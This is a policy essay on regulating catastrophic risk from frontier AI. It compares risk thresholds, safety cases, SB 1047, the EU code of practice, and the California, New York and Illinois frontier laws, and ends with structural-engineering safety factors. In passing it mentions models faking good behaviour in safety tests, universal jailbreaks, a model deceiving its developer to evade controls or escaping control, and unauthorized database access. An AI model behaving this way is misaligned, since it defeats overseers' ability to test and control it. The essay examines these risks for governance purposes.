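One of the goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a reactor. This added risk is hard to calculate for a particular plant because it depends on the containment building, the weather and the evacuation. The Commission therefore also uses a goal for an earlier event, severe damage to the reactor core, which should have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this goal would expect one such accident a century, and many of those accidents would kill nobody outside the plant. The Commission uses these numbers to guide its own decisions rather than as strict limits.

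Britain's nuclear regulator expects a site to keep the yearly probability of an accident that kills 100 or more people below 10⁻⁵. Its inspectors do not usually press for further reductions once the probability is below 10⁻⁷. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than the benefit is worth.

An OECD summary of discussions at the AI Action Summit, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns against relying on these analogies. Aviation regulators had decades of accidents to count, and engineers can test a valve until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Buhl and colleagues use a sample limit for AI of a 10⁻⁷ yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Estimating whether a model meets such a limit is much harder than writing one down.

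### From attempts to a yearly risk

The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers, all of them invented here. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt to cause mass harm with a model's help. The safeguards fail against 1% of the attempts, and 5% of the people who get past them succeed:

10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 successes a year

That is one success every 200 years on average. If the limit is 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in 10,000 years, the model exceeds it by a factor of 50.

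The developer can roughly estimate the number of attempts from police records and from the suspicious accounts it finds, though both miss people. It can pay testers to attack the safeguards and count how often they get through. The chance that an attacker who gets through then succeeds is the least certain of these inputs, because nobody can safely run the experiment to the end and there are few real cases to study. Estimates have to come from trials of single steps and from expert opinion. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.05% to 50%, the result would range from half the limit to 500 times the limit, and whether the model passed would depend on which expert the developer believed.

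Even a shaky calculation shows the value of leaving the means open. The developer could require proof of identity, which might cut the attempts from ten to two. It could improve its filters so that they fail against 0.2% of attempts. And it could pay for better screening at the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which might halve an attacker's chance of success:

2 × 0.002 × 0.025 = 0.0001

This just meets the limit. Another developer might meet it with filters alone, if it could cut the filters' failure rate to 0.02%. An official who had to prescribe one of these packages for every developer would probably choose one that was wrong for some of them.

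Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds have a more principled basis than capability thresholds, but that estimates of risk are too unreliable to decide releases directly. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and make most decisions with the latter. In the invented example, a limit of 10⁻⁴ with ten attempts a year and safeguards that fail 1% of the time allows a chance of success of at most

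10⁻⁴ ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 0.001

The capability threshold would then be the point at which a model gives an attacker who has got past the safeguards more than a one in 1,000 chance of success. Testers would look for signs that a model had reached it. The American nuclear regulator did something similar when it moved from a target for deaths among people living near a plant to one for core damage.

A capability threshold derived from a risk threshold has a reason behind it, so outsiders can check whether a change is justified. If a company showed that its safeguards had become ten times more reliable, for example, it could raise the tolerable chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. Without the risk threshold, outsiders would see only that the company had relaxed its own rule.

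Developers have mostly skipped the first step, which is to state how likely and how severe a harm they would tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies use capability thresholds as a proxy instead. Companies also tend to assess "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what already exists, but they measure it from different baselines. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it sets no tolerable probability for such harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 10% on this criterion.

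*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. For cyberattacks, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests building each threshold from several elements, because each one makes the threshold more specific and easier to quantify. It also notes that people have not agreed on when a risk becomes intolerable, a question that modelling cannot settle.

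A risk threshold also gives companies a motive to underestimate risk. Most of the experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* agreed that companies might do this, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It is easiest to do with the least-known input, because a favourable guess about it is hard to disprove.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case lets other people challenge the estimate and its assumptions. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Buhl and colleagues, it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

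*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a set threshold. The argument is that the assistant could do so only by helping novices along one route, and that the safeguards make this route too slow for most of them. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

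The main evidence comes from a red team, a group of people whom the developer pays to get around the safeguards. They try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. It then estimates the yearly harm:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts expected in a year, and *D* is the average damage if one succeeds. The function *p(t)* gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after an attacker has spent time *t* on it, and *f(t)* describes how attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across attackers. The developer calculates *R* with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

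In the formula, safeguards count as a delay. Suppose, in an invented example, that a novice needs 30 answers and could get two a day from an assistant with no safeguards, which would take 15 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 45 days of work, the novice has the same chance of success on day 60 that they would otherwise have had on day 15. A novice who gives up after a month would not reach that point.

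The rest of the safety case defends the assumptions behind this estimate. Some of its claims, with the evidence for them, are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk by only one route | Experts' assessment of dangerous-capability tests |
| The red team is better at evasion than most novices | The developer hires skilled people, pays them well for success and gives them no stake in the company |
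| The assistant behaves in tests as it will in use | Models do not seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to survive safety testing |
| The risk estimate errs on the side of caution | Experts' assessment of its assumptions |
| The developer will correct a worsening risk within a month | Written procedures |

Laying the argument out like this shows where it is weak. Two of the five claims in the table rest on expert opinion. The claim about faking was a judgement about the models of 2025, so a developer would need new evidence for each later model. It is also unclear whether outsiders can trust the evidence. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

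Clymer and colleagues justify the one-month deadline by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request. In their example the risk took three months to rise above T, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that reacted within a month would be in time. But a month would be far too long if an attacker could do the damage in a few days, and the paper leaves that problem unsolved.

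*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on AI safety cases for rarely treating them as tools for managing hazards throughout a system's life. This example does better than most, since its red team keeps working after release. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also requires the developer to write a new safety case once the system has improved by more than they expect from a year of better prompting and software tools, and from some further training.

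Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners in other industries mostly believe they do. Such evidence is hard to get because the accidents that safety cases should prevent are rare.

### Reasonable care in California

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have imposed an outcome requirement on frontier AI. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". If such a risk remained, they could not have released the model or used it themselves for much beyond training and testing.

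The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill therefore set only part of a risk threshold. It specified the severity of the harm, partly in dollars, but used the word "unreasonable" instead of specifying a probability.

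To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

None of these would have been conclusive, so a developer could still have lost with excellent paperwork or won with an unusual protocol.

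The state's attorney general could have sued over a violation that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The civil penalty for a first violation of this kind was at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. A court could also have awarded damages and ordered the developer to stop. The bill used the other kinds of rule too. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a cost threshold determined which models it covered, and developers had to write a safety protocol and hire auditors every year. Because of the veto, no court had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for an AI model.

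### Acceptable risk in the European code

European law has got further. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice completed in July 2025, describes one way for developers of systemic-risk models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting access or recalling it, then add safeguards and assess the risk again.

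The company judges whether risks are acceptable by criteria set beforehand in its framework. For the main risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, and the company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached.

The company must also leave a safety margin to allow for a model that improves after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything it can do, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 60% on some test. If the company thinks its testers may have missed ten points of ability, and that better tools will add five more before the next assessment, it should act at 45%. These numbers are invented. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but sets no formula or minimum.

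Before release, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This report is close to a safety case. The code also gives companies some choice of methods. They may replace many of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives, and the preamble says that methods that are at least as safe and cost less deserve recognition.

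However, each company chooses how much risk to accept, so two signatories could estimate the same risk and make opposite decisions. Their estimates need not contain numbers, since the code accepts a rating such as "moderate". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that risk tolerance may differ between companies, but that fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from adjusting them to suit an imminent release. ARI instead wants the US government to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, because otherwise companies define safety on their own terms.

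### Is such a duty too vague to obey?

A developer told to avoid unreasonable risk may not know what it has to do in practice. The rule doesn't specify, and a court might do so only after a disaster. The duty is also hard for officials to enforce, because a developer can defend almost any decision as reasonable. A vague duty could therefore make careful companies too cautious while hardly affecting careless ones.

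Courts have nevertheless enforced duties like this for a long time. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care in driving, surgery and building maintenance without listing every precaution. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. It prevents an expected loss of 0.004 × $1 billion, or $4 million a year, so a reasonable developer would install it.

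Hand had also held in 1932 that tugboat owners could be liable for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few other tugs had radios. By the same principle, an AI company could not escape liability by showing that its rivals were just as careless. SB 1047 followed this principle by making comparisons with other developers relevant but not decisive.

The analogy has limits. Negligence law became usable because courts decided many cases about ordinary accidents, and no such body of cases exists for AI catastrophes. Hand's inequality also requires the same probabilities that developers find hard to estimate. A lawsuit after a catastrophe does little good if the damage exceeds the company's assets.

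Licensing deals with the last problem by having the regulator decide in advance. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a facility. The legal duty may be just as broad as "reasonable care", but the operator learns whether its own plant is acceptable before it starts. Published guidance can reduce the uncertainty further, as it does for stairs in England, and SB 1047 would have required new guidance every year. A developer might well prefer this to having no stated standard. ARI says that, as of August 2026, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

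But licensing puts a lot of trust in the reviewers. Buhl and colleagues warn that a poor safety case may get through, that officials have more room to do a company undue favours, and that outsiders may struggle to check decisions based on long and partly secret documents. Good reviewers are also scarce. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, which would leave the unit time for little more than a brief look at each. Even a regulator that judges outcomes therefore needs a well-chosen threshold for deciding which models to review.

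## The case for regulating how the developer manages risk

A regulator can check whether a company did what it promised, even if it cannot name the right safeguards or measure the remaining risk. California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws around such promises, and each requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. None of these laws sets a maximum level of risk or a test score that blocks a release.

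This approach needs far fewer expert officials than licensing does. But it leaves the company to decide whether a model is safe enough, and supporters of outcome requirements most want someone outside the company to make that decision.

### Leashes and guardrails

Cary Coglianese's 2003 paper with Lazer explained when each kind of rule works. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), written with the computer scientist Colton Crum, applies the same reasoning to AI. It compares fixed rules to roadside guardrails, which engineers can install because they know where the road goes. A regulator who writes a fixed rule for AI needs to know which designs are dangerous or which outputs to forbid, but AI tools differ too much and change too fast for anyone outside the companies to know this. For example, a ban on using race as an input would not stop a model from discriminating by postal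 code, and it could make the problem harder for the developer to find.

Regulation can leave a firm free to explore as long as someone supervises how it manages risk. The firm must plan for risks, act on the plan, check the results, correct what went wrong, and repeat the process. It would record what its system is for and how it could fail, have people attack the system during training, and keep monitoring it after release. A regulator or an outside auditor could read the records.

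Coglianese and Crum apply the idea to a 2018 accident in Arizona, when a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a street at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was or whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, though that need is easier to see in hindsight and a reviewer could have missed it too. Requiring human oversight also does little if the human is not paying attention. The person on board to take over if the software failed was allegedly watching television on a phone.

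Oversight can be stricter for more dangerous systems. A regulator might require more frequent monitoring or fuller disclosure of test results, or might insist on approving the firm's plan for managing risk, which would come close to licensing. Coglianese and Crum also accept some fixed rules for well-understood dangers. For instance, the law could require a chatbot to give the details of a crisis hotline when a user asks how to self-harm.

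Supporters of management-based rules cite evidence that they have worked elsewhere, including a drop in toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and a drop in foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP) plans. In both cases researchers could count the harm before and after the rule, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

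Much of the argument about variety concerns AI in general, from film recommendations to pizza-delivery robots. Frontier laws cover only a handful of companies and a short list of disasters, so the range of uses is a weaker reason to make those laws flexible. The speed of change is a stronger reason, because a safeguard that legislators prescribe this year may not suit the models companies build two years later.

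A more recent proposal puts even more weight on what happens after release. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, a commentary for Fortune, Stoica (2026) calls for an "AI Safety Management System" based on continuous evaluation of how AI behaves in the real world. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded several technology companies, argues that no test before release can anticipate every task, tool and setting a system will encounter. Stoica would treat AI much as society treats people, who can act freely but are held responsible for harm and supervised in risky work such as medicine. Duties would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection.

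Despite its name, the proposal contains few details about management, and it favours outcome-based rules about harm. The comparison with people also works badly for the worst risks. A society can wait until after most crimes to act because one person can rarely kill thousands, but governments restrict access to explosives and dangerous pathogens before anyone misuses them. Stoica keeps pre-release testing as a baseline, so the disagreement is partly about how much to rely on such testing.

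### Covering the company instead of the model

A duty to manage risk well falls on an organization, and the law could also define its scope by organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier AI law cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open what the covered companies would have to do.

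They also argue that compute thresholds already miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used too little compute to reach the threshold in SB 1047. A company could also run dozens of such models as a team, which might be as dangerous as one large model.

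Other dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method that a foreign government then steals, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has the data. Each might pass an assessment alone, but together they could help someone build a weapon.

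A law that applied only to models shown to have dangerous abilities would let a developer avoid regulation by not looking for them, and the public depends on developers to look.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with banking regulation. American law regulates each drug separately because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole because a failure in the bank's procedures can suddenly make a sound product risky. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's product, since its safety depends on whether the company keeps finding and blocking new attacks.

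However, spending is a proxy too. A company that spends $300 million to copy a rival's dangerous model would fall outside the sample rule. A large technology company would also have to separate its spending on general-purpose models from its spending on other systems, such as those that select advertisements, and it could dispute where to draw the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond to the general worry about outdated triggers by arguing that the leading companies change much more slowly than their models. That makes a spending threshold easier to maintain, but the rule would still miss a company that copies a dangerous model for less than the threshold.

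The American laws combine the two approaches. A compute threshold identifies frontier models, a revenue test identifies large developers, and many of the duties concern how those companies run themselves. But the frameworks only have to cover frontier models, so a large developer's equivalent of o1-mini could fall outside the framework if its training used too little compute.

### What the three states require

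California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) is meant to prevent disasters, and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

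A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decides which results should stop a release.

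The procedural duties are much more prescriptive. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. By the time it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An official can check whether the developer published or sent each document on time without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

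New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the scheme. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, notes that the Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same model. Its framework duty begins in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

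| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if somebody faces imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
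| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million |

The Illinois reporting deadlines come from the state Senate's version of the bill, and the maximum fine comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers.

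California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with senior management every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), while the Illinois law does.

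The audit is the main addition in Illinois. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, check the developer's compliance with the Act, and assess its internal controls. This responds to Coglianese and Crum's warning that, without ongoing oversight, firms may write the required plans and merely "go through the motions". But the audit checks whether a company follows its framework, and the framework itself may be weak.

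### Following a weak framework

One developer might promise to withhold any model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen until it has blocked that help. Another, with an equally capable model, might promise to consider further safeguards if a model can design a new pathogen unaided. Both frameworks describe a threshold and a response, so both could satisfy SB 53. If each developer then released a model that could help the novice, and added no safeguards, only the first would break the law, because only the first would have broken its promise.

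A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing a lax one, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. California's maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. Under SB 53 as written, a developer could also loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new wording the next day, and publish its reasons on 31 March, although it would have to publish its risk summary by the time of release.

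Americans for Responsible Innovation made this criticism in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), which states that no existing law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. The California and New York laws support this claim. Each requires the developer to describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but neither defines "adequate" or forbids releasing a model whose safeguards are inadequate. California's legislature wrote that public safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", but only in a statement of intent. The claim needs qualifying for Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, though companies that follow its code of practice choose how much risk to accept.

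ARI also writes that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples, so the claim is hard to assess. All three have moved away from some fixed numbers, such as testing intervals or pass marks, but that alone does not prove that they became less careful.

ARI's own blueprint, published in August 2026, would separate the question of whether a company follows its framework from the question of whether that framework meets a minimum federal standard. A private auditor could eventually answer the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government because the answer affects what future rules should require. The Illinois audit mostly addresses the first question. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a check on whether the developer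 has "substantially complied" with the Act.

Some New York legislators want to go further. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would create minimum standards for frameworks. A state office would set these standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the summary in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). That would add an outcome requirement. Officials would have to define "unreasonable", as a court would have had to do under SB 1047, but they could do so in published standards before a disaster, so developers would know what to aim for.

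A developer with a weak framework still has duties under other laws, which SB 53 preserves. People harmed by its model could sue for negligence, and the published framework might help them show that the developer knew of a danger and did little about it. A court would then decide whether the framework was adequate, but only after the harm had occurred.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

In SB 53, California's legislators chose disclosure partly because they did not know what a good standard would be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this choice. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose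 the evidence behind it, and public bodies check what they disclose.

Singer also co-wrote the California report that first proposed this approach, so some of the people defending it helped design it. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports. Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI.

This argument addresses part of ARI's criticism. Once several developers have published frameworks, officials can compare them, see which commitments companies manage to keep, and turn the best into minimum standards. ARI calls the state laws "necessary steps" and would draw on developers' published commitments when setting its own standards. Singer and colleagues write that the United States should not stop at SB 53 in governing advanced AI. The two sides mostly disagree about timing. ARI wants a federal minimum now,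 to be raised as knowledge improves, while the Carnegie report puts more weight on learning first.

How much anyone learns depends on what companies have to disclose. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep a report anonymous.

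The definition of a critical safety incident is a larger problem. Three of its four parts apply only after someone has been harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights, for instance, the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model's break-in to an outside company's database might therefore not count if it hurt nobody and the model did not deceive its developer. Singer and colleagues cite unauthorized access to external databases as evidence that risks once thought hypothetical have become real, and write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

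## How structural codes turn a target reliability into fixed numbers

Whether officials set minimum standards for AI now or wait for more evidence, someone will eventually have to choose numbers and explain how much safety they provide. Structural engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and their solution combines two kinds of rule. A committee sets a performance goal for how reliable beams, columns and walls should be, then works out fixed factors that roughly achieve it and publishes them in a code. An engineer designing a beam applies these factors as a prescriptive rule and never has to calculate a probability.

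The method needs statistics on loads and materials, and a large stock of structures that people already consider safe. AI regulators currently have no equivalent of either, so they could not simply copy it.

### One factor for everything

A safety factor was originally the load that broke a test piece divided by the load the piece had to carry in use. Beckmann (1980) explains in *Safety factors* that engineers changed the definition once they believed they could calculate stresses (force per unit area) accurately. They divided the material's strength by a safety factor and called the result the permissible stress. A design passed if the calculated stresses under everyday loads stayed below that value.

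A code might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the level at which steel starts to stretch permanently, which implies a safety factor of 1 ÷ 0.6, or 5/3. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, describes this factor as a value judgement based on experience and says nobody knew the risk of failure. The approach worked well while building methods changed slowly and engineers had time to learn from mistakes.

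The single factor had to cover very different uncertainties. A beam may be weaker than its specification or carry more than the designer expected. Some loads are also much easier to predict than others. Engineers can calculate a concrete slab's weight from its dimensions, but they cannot know how much snow will fall on it in the next 50 years.

### The reliability index

To compare designs, engineers needed a measure that took account of this variation. They describe variation by the standard deviation, the typical distance of a value from the average. The reliability index, β, is the distance between expected strength and expected load, measured in standard deviations of their difference:

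β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(sd of strength² + sd of load²)

A beam fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. The reliability index, β, is the average amount by which strength exceeds load, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. If strength and load vary independently and both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

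Suppose two beams each have an average strength of twice the average load. Their strengths vary by 10%, but the load on the first varies by 20% and the load on the second by 40%:

| | First beam | Second beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean load | 100 | 100 |
| Mean strength | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation of strength | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of load | 20 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | √(20² + 20²) = 28.3 | √(20² + 40²) = 44.7 |
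| β | 100 ÷ 28.3 = 3.5 | 100 ÷ 44.7 = 2.2 |
| Probability of failure | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 80 |

Both beams have a safety factor of 2, yet the second is about 60 times as likely to fail. To make it as reliable as the first, the engineer would have to raise its average strength from 200 to about 270.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), gives the variation as about 10% for the weight of a building, 25% for the greatest load from people and furniture over 50 years, and 37% for the greatest wind load. A single safety factor therefore protects a heavy building better than a light one. Under the old rules, a thick concrete roof and a thin one designed for the same snow could have the same permissible stress, but the thick roof would be less likely to fail because its own weight, which is predictable, made up more of its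 load.

### When loads pull in opposite directions

The single factor works worst when one load cancels another. On 1 November 1965, three of the eight concrete cooling towers at the Ferrybridge C power station in Yorkshire collapsed in a gale that reached 80 miles per hour, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1965), the record of Britain's Parliament.

Wind tends to tip a tower over, pulling up on the side facing the wind, while the tower's weight presses that side down. Concrete resists squeezing well but cracks easily when pulled apart, so designers add steel bars where they expect a net upward pull. Moncrieff (2021), in *CP114 and partial safety factors*, a letter to The Structural Engineer, explains that CP114, the British concrete code of the time, applied the whole safety factor to the materials and none to the loads. At the design wind speed, the weight of the Ferrybridge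 towers was just enough to prevent a net upward pull, so the towers contained only nominal vertical reinforcement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weight presses down with 100 units of force and the wind pulls up with 80. The wall stays in compression, so the design looks safe. A safety factor on the steel makes no difference, because the calculated tension is zero and would pass under any limit. If the designer first multiplies the wind force by 1.4, the uplift becomes 112, and the designer must add steel to resist 12 units of tension.

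A 1980 report for the American National Bureau of Standards shows how a safety factor can hide a small margin. In its example, weight compresses a wall with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch and wind pulls on it with 500, leaving a net tension of 100. The wall can withstand a tension of 200, so its safety factor appears to be 2. But a 20% increase in wind force raises the pull to 600 and the net tension to 200, the most the wall can withstand. Wind force increases with the square of wind speed, so a wind only about 10% faster than the designer assumed would produce that increase.

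The same report cites the Ferrybridge collapse as a failure of this kind. Moncrieff thinks the cause is still open to debate, though the accident drew attention to a real flaw in the code. The journal's editors point out that the walls also had a single layer of steel and little resistance to bending, so they depended on an exact shape that the builders did not achieve. A better factor on wind might not have corrected this weakness.

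After an official inquiry, engineers began examining every British cooling tower at least 250 feet high, at some 31 power stations, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1966). CP110, the code that introduced partial safety factors to British concrete design in 1972, changed the design method for all structures rather than treating opposing loads as a special case.

### A factor for each uncertainty

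A partial safety factor is a separate multiplier for each uncertain quantity, such as one load or one material. In the American format, the designer checks that

φ × nominal strength ≥ γ₁ × load₁ + γ₂ × load₂ + …

Engineers calculate the nominal strength from standard formulas and the material's specified properties. The resistance factor φ reduces this strength to allow for weak material, inaccurate dimensions and errors in the formulas. The load factors γ usually increase the loads, with larger increases for less predictable loads. The European format works the same way but divides the strength by a material factor instead of multiplying it by φ.

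The American factors in this table come from the National Bureau of Standards report, and the European ones from BSI's *Eurocode* (2002), the British edition of the European standard for structural design. Individual countries can change the European values.

| Load | US factor, 1980 | Eurocode factor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the structure, if it adds to the total | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Weight of the structure, if it opposes another load | 0.9 | 1.0 for strength; 0.9 for overturning |
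| People and furniture | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Snow | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Wind | 1.3 | 1.5 |

These factors treat the two concrete roofs differently. Suppose that each carries a total load of 100, but the thick roof's own weight accounts for 80 and the thin roof's for only 20. Snow makes up the rest:

Thick roof: 1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20 = 128

Thin roof: 1.2 × 20 + 1.6 × 80 = 152

The thin roof needs 19% more strength, whereas a single factor would have required the same strength for both. For the tower with 100 units of weight and 80 of uplift, the American factors give 1.3 × 80 − 0.9 × 100, or 14 units of tension. The European factors for strength give 20.

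Partial factors also account for loads that rarely peak together. The strongest wind in 50 years is unlikely to arrive on the day an office is at its fullest, so when a designer checks a building for extreme wind, the American rule adds only half the nominal load from people and furniture.

However, designers can still apply the factors mechanically and gain no safety. Beckmann gives the example of an object resting on a slope, whose weight both pushes it downhill and creates the friction that holds it. If the downhill force is 50 and the friction can resist 60, multiplying the weight by 1.4 raises them to 70 and 84, and the ratio is still 1.2.

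### Measuring the safety of existing buildings

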